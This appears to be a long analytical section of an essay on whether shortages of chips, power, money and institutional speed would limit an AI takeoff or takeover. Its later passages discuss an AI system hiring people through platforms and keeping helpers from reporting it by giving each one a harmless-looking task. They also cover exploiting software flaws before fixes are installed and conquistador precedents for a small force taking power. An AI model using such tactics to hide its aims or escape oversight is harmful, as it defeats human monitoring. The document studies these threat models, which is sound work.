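The supply of AI chips grows quickly by the standards of heavy industry. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock, measured by computing capacity, grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. That estimate dates from January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In October, Epoch AI reported that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. If the lower rate continues, the growth of the whole stock will fall towards it, because a stock can't grow faster than the additions to it for long.

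Growth of 3.3-fold a year would multiply the stock by about 390 in five years, and growth of 2.5-fold a year would multiply it by about 100. The difference hardly matters over a few weeks, because the stock grows by 2.3 percent a week at the higher rate and 1.8 percent at the lower one. A takeoff that lasted a month would therefore run almost entirely on chips that existed when it began.

### Making the chips

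Companies such as Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips, but nearly all of them send the designs to one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC prints circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers and cuts them into logic dies, the parts that do the arithmetic. Printing the finest patterns requires machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is fast, expensive and made mostly by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC then joins the dies and the memory into one unit, a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) points out that output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these steps.

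Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes a chip's logic dies about 16 weeks before the chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. An order therefore takes about four months even if every factory has room for it, and in late 2026 few do.

A new factory for logic dies takes two to four years to build, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, which make the newest AI chips, have run near or above their planned capacity since late 2025, partly because the company has put off maintenance. TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, an account of its October earnings call. Its second Arizona factory should start production in the third quarter of 2027, and an extra 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan should follow in the first half of 2028.

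Memory will probably stay scarce for longer. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* reports that SK Hynix has sold all its high-bandwidth memory through 2029, and that the shortage should last at least until new factories open in 2028. The research firm Counterpoint expects the industry's capacity for DRAM, the main type of working memory, to grow by only 50 percent between 2026 and 2028. High-bandwidth memory is made of DRAM but uses three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, so each gigabyte made for an AI chip means several fewer for phones and laptops.

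Packaging capacity can grow faster, although packaging equipment now takes up to eight months to arrive instead of three to six. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry estimates that TSMC can package over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and aims for 227,000 in 2027. But substrates, the layered boards that connect finished packages to the rest of the computer, have also run short. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Substrate shortages emerge as AI chip market’s new bottleneck* reports that supplier Samsung Electro-Mechanics is expanding plants in Korea and Vietnam, where the new lines should start production in September 2028 and June 2030.

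Manufacturers could have avoided some of this shortage by building earlier. CNAS explains that memory makers have often added factories during a boom and lost money when demand fell. Repeated busts have reduced the number of significant producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. TSMC and the main memory companies invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had already set off the rush for AI chips. The chip supply in 2026 therefore reflects what a few cautious companies believed about AI two or three years earlier.

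A rich buyer can't do much to make the chip supply grow faster. The fund manager Carl Kawaja recalled Elon Musk saying that he had offered Samsung a long-term purchase commitment for memory, then financing guarantees for new factories, and heard both times that everyone else was offering the same. A large customer can still get chips ahead of a small one, so one company's share can change much faster than the total. W5 Technologies, an Arizona defence supplier, learned days after its servers had supposedly shipped that the seller had given them to a "more important order".

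### Buildings and electricity

A data centre takes one to three years to build, but the grid infrastructure to power it takes five to 15, according to Mercer (2026) in *Why some data centers wait years for electricity*. Developers also face shortages of skilled workers and equipment, and opposition from local residents. Goldman Sachs expects only 50 to 60 percent of planned capacity to come online, according to Martucci (2026) in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*.

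A local grid operator usually controls the connection, so a developer can't go to a competitor. PJM, which runs the largest American grid, takes two years just to study a large new connection. In November 2026 it proposed cutting this to 12 months, according to The Business Times' *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times*. PJM is already about 6.8 gigawatts short of the supply it needs for reliable service, roughly the output of seven large nuclear reactors. TechRadar's *European data center builders could be waiting six years to get connected* describes a survey that found large data centres in Europe wait 6.1 years on average for a connection. The company behind the survey sells on-site power equipment, so it benefits if people think the grid is slow.

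American developers have requested 1,066 gigawatts of connections, equal to about 83 percent of the country's large-scale generating capacity. Much of this demand isn't real. TechRadar's *'How do you know what's real?'* explains that developers file the same project with several utilities and that speculators reserve places they hope to sell. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects utilities to commit to about 28 percent of the total. When the utility Exelon began requiring financial commitments, its list of likely data-centre projects shrank from 18 gigawatts to 11.

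Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power, usually from natural gas. But a gas turbine takes about five years to arrive and a transformer two to three, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of work by the International Energy Agency (IEA). Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the world's large gas turbines. Developers have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site power and are building 5.6 gigawatts. A site that relies on its own gas plant also needs 30 to 70 percent more generating equipment than its demand alone would require, because it has no grid as backup.

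These delays have not stopped the boom, because many projects opening in 2026 began years earlier. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports satellite data showing that the capacity of data centres built specifically for AI more than tripled in 18 months. CNAS found that the most common constraint was power in 2024 and 2025 and chips in 2026. The two shortages are connected, because companies order fewer chips when they expect to wait for power, which gives chip makers less reason to expand.

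### What keeps the chip stock growing

Part of the growth comes from better chips. Epoch AI finds that the performance of a single AI chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. For total capacity to grow 2.5-fold a year, the number of chips must also grow by nearly 60 percent a year. One source of better performance has been the use of shorter numbers. Chips do arithmetic about twice as fast when the numbers have half as many digits, but designers have already cut the usual format from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which leaves little or no room for further cuts.

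AI companies have also taken manufacturing capacity from other industries. In 2025 the four largest chip designers used only about 12 percent of the world's advanced logic dies, but over 90 percent of its advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. AI now accounts for most of the demand for DRAM. Even if it took all the rest, and total capacity rose by the forecast 50 percent, the supply of DRAM for AI would grow less than threefold between 2026 and 2028. Two more years of 2.5-fold annual growth would multiply the computing capacity added each quarter by more than six. Unless the forecast for memory is far too low, each new unit of computing will have less than half as much memory, or growth in computing will slow.

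Electricity forecasts also suggest that growth in computing will slow. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025. If leading chips keep getting about 40 percent more efficient each year, or 5.4-fold in five years, that electricity would run about 16 times as much computing as in 2025. Computing would then grow 1.7-fold a year, much slower than the recent rate. However, the IEA and Epoch AI may not be counting the same facilities. The IEA's figures for 2025, when electricity use by these data centres rose 50 percent, also imply slower growth in computing than Epoch AI measured. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but has difficulty delivering it to the right places.

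Total capacity can hide sudden jumps in one part of the market. Broadcom, which helps Google produce its own AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. It shipped 65 percent more chips, and they were more powerful. The same page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because new hardware also moves data faster. The amount of work agents can do may therefore grow faster than counts of chips or operations suggest.

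Computing is also becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, slightly faster than the growth in capacity added worldwide each quarter. A developer with the largest site can therefore expand its training runs faster than the industry as a whole grows.

### Who pays for it

The largest technology companies spent over $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and the IEA expects that to rise by 75 percent in 2026, to roughly $700 billion. Computing per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years, which is 32 percent a year. Together, higher spending and better chips would multiply computing by about 2.3 a year (1.75 × 1.32), which explains most of the recent 2.5-fold annual growth in computing.

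Spending would have to rise about 1.9-fold every year to sustain that rate. It would pass $1 trillion in 2027 and reach about $9 trillion in 2030, more than a quarter of the American economy in 2026. Spending on that scale would probably require AI to have already transformed the economy. Rising revenue from AI could pay for some of the increase, but the IEA says data centres now cost too much for companies to fund from their own balance sheets. Companies also need outside funding, so the pace of building depends on what lenders and investors expect AI to earn.

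Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. In its late-November report, the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in a company that uses the money to buy its chips. The Bank warned that such arrangements make trouble in one place more likely to spread, and that share prices still looked stretched on some measures even after falling. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value in October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

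A fall in share prices can make new data centres harder to finance, though it doesn't shut existing ones. Chipmakers would quickly notice if their biggest buyers slowed down, the analyst Zavier Wong said in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter*. In mid-October, TSMC still planned to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026 and to keep increasing its investment with demand, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*.

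If investors withdrew, the stock of chips would grow more slowly, but the existing chips would remain and their owners would compete harder for customers. Rents would probably fall, and the weather agent's $10,000 would buy more chip-hours. A financial crash would therefore hold back the largest developers while making computing cheaper for small projects, including any run by an unauthorised AI system.

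### AI that designs and builds chips

AI itself might make the supply of computing grow faster, through two loops that Forethought describes. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Better chips make AI more capable, and it then designs still better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots do the physical work, from mining raw materials to running factories, so each generation of machines can build more machines.

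As with software, each loop speeds up by itself only if doubling the effort more than doubles the result. Historically, each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has produced roughly five doublings of computing per dollar. Those inputs include laboratories and test equipment, which AI can't replace by thinking, so Forethought expects a smaller return from AI's contribution alone. It estimates about a 65 percent chance that the chip technology loop could sustain an acceleration by itself. Its estimate for the production loop is about 80 percent, because twice as many robots could build roughly twice as many new robots even if nobody improved the design. These are rough judgements that leave out obstacles such as regulation and war.

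Both loops take a long time to start working. Suppose an AI invented a chip ten times as good as the best existing one, and TSMC could make it on its present machines without testing. The first chips would ship about 16 weeks later. At the recent rate of growth, the chips that manufacturers ship in three months add about 26 percent to the world's computing capacity. If every chip shipped in the next three months used the new design, they would add about 260 percent instead, and the world would have about 3.6 times its original capacity about seven months after the invention. A tenfold improvement in software could reach chips already in use within days, or within a few months if it required training a new model.

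The example leaves out most of the difficulties. A real design usually needs several rounds of testing, and a new manufacturing process may need machines that nobody has built yet. Forethought expects AI to take over chip research later than software research, because the experiments happen in the physical world and much of the knowledge passes directly from one specialist to another. The production loop is slower still, since it needs capable robots as well as new factories. So neither loop could drive a takeoff within weeks. An AI system couldn't start either one without the cooperation of companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

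The delays might shrink, because AI could find ways to build factories faster. Forethought considers it plausible that growth that starts at the 2020–2024 pace could eventually double AI's effective compute within months or less. It also describes a less steady course, in which software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst and then slows until better hardware arrives. Hardware would then limit progress midway through the takeoff, though not at the start.

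### How far present systems are from physical limits

The human brain, which is the usual evidence that more efficient AI designs are possible, runs on about 20 watts, while one AI chip uses about 1,000. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* that a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations over a lifetime of learning. Spread over 30 years, or about a billion seconds, that is about 10^15 operations a second. Nobody can measure the figure directly, because neurons don't do arithmetic the way chips do, and the estimate could easily be a hundred times too high or too low.

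Davidson and colleagues assume that the brain does 10^15 operations a second. At 20 watts, that is 5 × 10^13 operations per joule. They put the best chips at about 10^13. On these figures, the brain is only about five times as efficient as the best chips, and one 1,000-watt chip does about ten times as many operations a second as a brain. If the brain does a hundred times as much computing as they assume, the chip does about a tenth as much as a brain.

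The gap in learning is much larger. Davidson and colleagues assume that training a model as capable as top human experts would take 10^29 operations, 100,000 times as many as a person's lifetime of learning. At 10^13 operations per joule, that training run would use about 2.8 terawatt-hours of electricity. A brain uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in 30 years, roughly what an average American home uses in six months. The comparison slightly favors the brain, because the model would know far more than any person and its developer could copy it as often as its chips allowed. But it suggests that chips powerful enough for human-level thinking may already be common, and that we lack a training method that gets as much learning from each operation as the brain does.

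Such a method would seriously weaken the budget version of the resource argument. A chip that does 10^16 operations a second would need about 27,800 hours to do 10^24, which would cost about $300,000 at the November price of a B300. Chips run well below full speed during training, so the cost might be closer to $1 million. That is far more than the weather agent's $10,000 but less than OpenAI spent, at list prices, on the run that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. At the same price and full speed, a run of 10^29 operations would cost $30 billion.

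The brain is probably not the best possible learner either. People spend little of their lives studying, their brains have to fit inside a skull, and they can share what they know only through language. Davidson and colleagues estimate that better data and learning methods could add four to 12 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) to the five that separate their assumed model from a brain, for a total of nine to 17. The midpoint is 13, though Forethought's later essay uses 12 in its main analysis, and both figures are little more than informed guesses.

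The estimate for chip technology has a firmer basis. Landauer's limit, a result in physics, says that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. At room temperature, one joule can pay for at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures. Davidson and colleagues assume that an operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, so a perfect conventional chip could do

3 × 10^20 ÷ 10 = 3 × 10^19 operations per joule

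Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, would allow three million times the efficiency of present chips. Existing methods of making chips could probably achieve a 200-fold improvement. A computer that never erased information could in principle exceed the limit, but nobody knows whether such machines would be practical.

Davidson and colleagues use energy as the limit on chip production. AI chips used between 0.1 and 0.3 percent of the world's electricity when they wrote. They suggest that this share could grow a hundredfold, and that solar power on Earth could increase the energy the economy captures by about 3,000 times. Together, these would increase the energy available for AI chips 300,000-fold. Capturing all of the sun's output in space would multiply that by another billion.

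The table shows how long each of these margins would last at recent rates of improvement. The rate for software is the threefold yearly gain in training efficiency, and the rate for production is the growth in electricity use by AI-focused data centres in 2025.

| Source of growth | Estimated room | Recent growth per year | Years until the limit at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 10 trillion-fold | 3-fold | 27 |
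| Chip technology, existing methods | 200-fold | 1.4-fold | 16 |
| Chip technology, up to Landauer's limit | 3 million-fold | 1.4-fold | 44 |
| Chip production, with energy on Earth | 300,000-fold | 1.5-fold | 31 |

Physical limits are therefore too far away to rule out a very large increase in what AI can do, but they are almost no help in predicting how soon it will happen. Davidson and colleagues warn that diminishing returns could slow progress long before it reaches any physical limit.

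The same caution applies to the brain, because the 10^24 operations cover only what one person's brain does in a lifetime. They leave out the evolutionary search that produced the brain, and an AI developer would have to run its own search. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, they would take more than ten years to match the brain, and some past gains depended on training runs getting bigger.

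If that search needs many experiments, when it succeeds will depend partly on how fast the chip stock grows. Suppose the search takes a thousand times as much experimental compute as a leading laboratory had in 2026. A laboratory whose compute grew 2.5-fold a year would reach that level in about seven and a half years, and one whose compute grew 1.7-fold a year would take 13.

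## Goals limited by something other than computing

More chips would shorten the search for a better training method, but they would do little for a drug company waiting for patients to finish a trial. One way to tell whether computing is what limits a goal is to ask how much sooner the agent would reach it with unlimited compute.

With more computing, an AI system would prove a theorem or find a software flaw much sooner, because the work is mostly thought. A political movement would gain less, since people have to decide to join it. A new drug would still have to go through trials, and somebody would still have to build a chip factory or equip an army.

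| Goal | What mostly limits it | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| A proof or a software flaw | Thought, and checking the result | Hours to weeks |
| A political movement or a company | People's trust and cooperation | Months to decades |
| A new drug | Trials on patients | Years |
| A chip factory or an army | Machines, materials and trained workers | Two to four years for the factory alone |

These are rough figures. Anthropic's model took 60 hours to find the attack on HAWK, but a hard open problem can remain unsolved after every attempt. The range for movements and companies is the least certain, because a message can reach millions of people in a day and still persuade very few of them.

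Many goals belong in more than one row. The weather agent can test a forecasting model against decades of past weather in a few hours, and more chips would make that faster. But a shipping company might want to watch the live forecasts for a whole winter before it signs a contract, and more computing wouldn't shorten that wait.

### How one slow step limits a project

Amdahl's law gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl presented the argument in 1967, when engineers hoped to make computers faster by adding processors. If a share *p* of the total time goes on work that becomes *s* times as fast, then

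speed-up of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, of which 90 are thinking and 10 are waiting for a laboratory. If AI makes the thinking instant, the project takes 10 weeks, which is ten times faster. A better AI can't shorten it further while the laboratory still takes 10 weeks.

The gain is much smaller when thinking takes up less of a project's time. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, gives the example of a project that spends 20 percent of its time writing the design. If that part became 20 times as fast, the whole project would be only 1.235 times as fast, or 1.25 times if the writing were instant. The 20 percent figure is an assumption.

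Once the thinking is fast, however, shortening the other steps saves a much larger share of the total time. Cutting five weeks of laboratory time would have shortened the original project by 5 percent, but it halves the 10-week project. A system that thinks quickly therefore has good reason to concentrate on the slow steps, for example by starting some laboratory work before the design is complete.

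Better thinking can also reduce the number of slow steps. Suppose a laboratory tests one drug candidate at a time, each test takes a year, and one candidate in ten works. Success takes ten years on average. If better analysis raises the odds to one in two, success takes two years on average, though each test still lasts a year. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that AI can improve the choice of the next experiment by comparing earlier results with competing hypotheses on a scale that no person could manage. How far the odds would rise is unknown and probably varies by disease.

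Amdahl's law applies to a fixed piece of work. An agent with more computing can also take on more work in the same time, a point known as Gustafson's law. If it backs ten drugs at once, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of success, it has a 65 percent chance of at least one success by the time a single trial would have ended. Noahpinion's *A golden age of science is coming*, a blog post by an AI optimist, similarly argues that even if a large number of AI researchers couldn't solve any one problem much faster, they could work on many problems in parallel. But ten trials cost ten times as much as one, so the weather agent couldn't do this with $10,000.

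*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to AI agents and treats human judgement as the part that extra agents can't speed up. If a tenth of a task is new enough to need a person's judgement, even a thousand agents can't make the task more than ten times as fast. This is a reasonable model of an assistant whose owner wants to make the decisions, but it fits a system with its own goals less well, because such a system might be able to judge for itself and wouldn't need to wait for approval.

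### Evidence that bottlenecks move

Scientists already report that AI has sped up some parts of their work and left them waiting on other parts. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech in *AI in Science* (2026). The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

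About 44 percent also said that their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages, such as experiments and data collection (Hall, 2026, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*). Among those who saved time, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of it checking what the AI produced. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is a little under two hours, so AI still leaves most of these scientists better off.

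The survey recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and it relies on scientists' own impressions. A longer backlog also does not show that the ideas in it are good. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Mihai Codreanu said that the study did not assess the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspected that many were worth considering. If they are, a laboratory may discover more without running more experiments, because it has better ideas to choose from. However, about half of the scientists said that AI encouraged them to choose safer projects.

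How much a field gains depends heavily on how it checks results. A computer can check a proof against formal rules, but a biologist has to make a predicted protein and test it in a living system to know whether it works. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that mathematics and theoretical computer science will speed up before other fields for this reason. Automated laboratories might let other fields catch up, but the Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that these laboratories are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. The laboratories can also be too expensive for many researchers.

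Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that most of the extra work developers produced with AI tools never reached users, even though software is entirely digital and should be an easy case for AI. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

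| Measure of output | Increase after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 17-fold |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (finished versions) | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the human work at each later stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which is low enough to make that effort a severe bottleneck. In the formula that Davidson applied to AI research, 0.25 corresponds to an *r* of −3. If AI output and human effort had equal weights, unlimited AI output would raise the final result by only 26 percent.

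Releases of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may have taken a long time to find them.

The study has no data on most software that companies write for their own use, and developers who adopt AI tools may differ from others in ways that matching can't correct for. The tools have also improved since the paper came out in May 2026. An agent that wrote programs only for itself could avoid many of these human stages, because nobody would have to review, release or download the programs. The weather agent can't avoid them because it has to find paying customers.

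### Whether institutions set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that the pace of that change depends more on people and organisations than on what the models can do. The survey and the software study both fit this position. Narayanan and Kapoor had developed the idea in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that compares AI to electricity and the internet.

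Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. Sceptics reply that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but that clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptics have identified the right obstacle but should also ask whether anyone can make the trials faster. Computer simulation might replace some tests, and regulators could change their procedures.

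They also doubt that AI can yet do all the thinking. Models have improved rapidly at tasks where success is easy to verify, but Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones. In their own test, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by agents based on leading models. So the top row of the first table may be too broad. An agent can verify that it has found a software flaw, but opening up a new field of research requires judging what would be worth finding.

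The argument is convincing about the spread of AI through an economy. A hospital that adopts a new diagnostic system, for example, has to train its staff, change its routines and settle who is responsible for mistakes. The argument is less convincing about what a single system could do to pursue its own goal, because some goals, such as stealing money from a bank, don't require any institution to adopt anything.

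Slow institutions can even help such a system. If an agent finds a software flaw in an hour and a hospital takes two months to install the fix, the agent has two months to use the flaw. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Improving resilience would also require organisations to change, so the delay they describe would slow that work too.

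### Working through other people

People who doubt that physical limits would protect anyone point out that the head of a large organisation achieves most things through others. An AI system could likewise persuade, hire or direct people without owning the laboratories, vehicles or factories they use.

AI agents can already hire people for physical tasks. On RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, agents search for people by skill, location and price. They also post tasks and pay for the results. More than 776,000 people had signed up by the platform's own count, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent, and the Law Isn’t Ready* (2026). Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports more than 11,000 job advertisements, including one that offered $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington. An agent helping to run a convention noticed that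 the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more.

These figures are better evidence of people's curiosity than of the amount of work available. If both describe roughly the same period, about 70 people signed up for each advertisement. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman and didn't make a single cent* (2026) describes a reporter's attempt to earn money on the site soon after it opened. JURIST adds that the agents usually act for a company or developer, so most of this is people hiring people through a program.

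Still, at $30 an hour the weather agent's $10,000 would buy about 333 hours, or eight weeks of one person's full-time work. It could hire more people if it earned more money. It could also buy specialised work from contract research organisations, which carry out individual stages of research for clients.

Hiring people lets an AI system act in the physical world, but it doesn't remove the delays there. A contract laboratory takes as long to grow a cell culture for an AI system as for anyone else, and a builder still has to wait for concrete to set.

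Using more helpers also makes it more likely that one of them will report something. Suppose each helper has a 1 percent chance per month of noticing and reporting something suspicious. The chance that nobody reports anything in a month is about 90 percent with ten helpers, but less than 1 percent with 500. A careful system could lower the risk by giving each helper a task that looked harmless, or by working for a goal that the helpers openly supported, as in a political movement, whose members don't have to be hidden.

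Persuasion might cost even less than hiring. In the trial that Apollo Research cited, people usually chose the option that their AI agent was secretly promoting. But they only had to accept a recommendation, which takes a moment. The trial is poor evidence that an AI system could persuade people to join a movement or risk prison for it, which may require years of commitment.

Some serious harms require neither a large workforce nor much industry. A country's computer networks and public services take many companies and decades of investment to build, but a small group can disrupt some of them by exploiting a software flaw. An agent that only wanted to cause damage might need little more than thought and access to such systems, in which case the long delays in the table would give no protection against it.

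An AI system could damage the economy without gaining control of it. The system runs on chips that wear out and need electricity, and people maintain the chips and the power supply. If its goal spans many years, wrecking the economy would also destroy what keeps it running, unless it had already found people or machines to do the maintenance. Dependence on industry therefore restrains a system with a long-term goal much more than one with a short-term goal.

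### Small groups that gained great power

Small groups of people have sometimes overcome far larger forces. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) used three such cases to dispute the view that an AI system would need more power than the rest of the world combined before it could take over.

In 1519 the governor of Cuba sent Hernán Cortés to Mexico with 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon, according to *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, a Macmillan textbook chapter. Two years later Cortés held the Aztec capital. Francisco Pizarro went to Peru with a smaller force and captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa, who had about 40,000 soldiers nearby and saw little to fear. By 1513 Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers.

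Kokotajlo credits the invaders' success mainly to better technology and strategy, but historians list more causes. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* cites boldness, firearms and horses, along with divisions within the two empires that brought the Spaniards local allies. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* describes how smallpox killed thousands in the Aztec capital in 1521 and badly weakened its army.

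Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's victories. That is a fair answer, but Afonso captured only trading ports, while the invaders who were helped by disease conquered civilisations.

The conquests are a better precedent for working through other people than for succeeding with few resources. Cortés began with 600 men, but by the time he won, whole peoples who resented Aztec rule were fighting on his side. An AI system might similarly find allies among rival companies or governments that each hoped to gain from helping it. The Spaniards and Portuguese also had states that could send them ships, weapons and more soldiers. In that respect they resemble a system backed by a large developer more than an escaped agent with a stolen account.

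Other differences make the comparison harder to use. The invaders could act in the physical world from the start, which an AI system may not be able to do. Atahualpa had no earlier experience of Europeans, whereas people have been writing about dangerous AI for decades and developers monitor their agents. A leading AI system may also face rivals with nearly the same abilities, some of which may help people defend themselves against it. On the other hand, a future system could have a much greater advantage in planning than any group of humans has had over another.

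The cases are also famous because the invaders won. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them reached Mexico, but his expedition isn't used as a precedent for a takeover. If 100 small expeditions each had a 3 percent chance of conquering an empire, about three would succeed, and a list of only the successes would make conquest look easy. The three cases aren't independent either, since the invaders came from two neighbouring countries within about 30 years.

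Kokotajlo, who warned readers that he was not a historian, accepted that one set of cases proves nothing about AI. A few successes refute the claim that a small force can never defeat a much larger one, but they don't show how often it happens. To find that out, somebody would have to list all the expeditions of the period, including the forgotten ones, and count how many failed.
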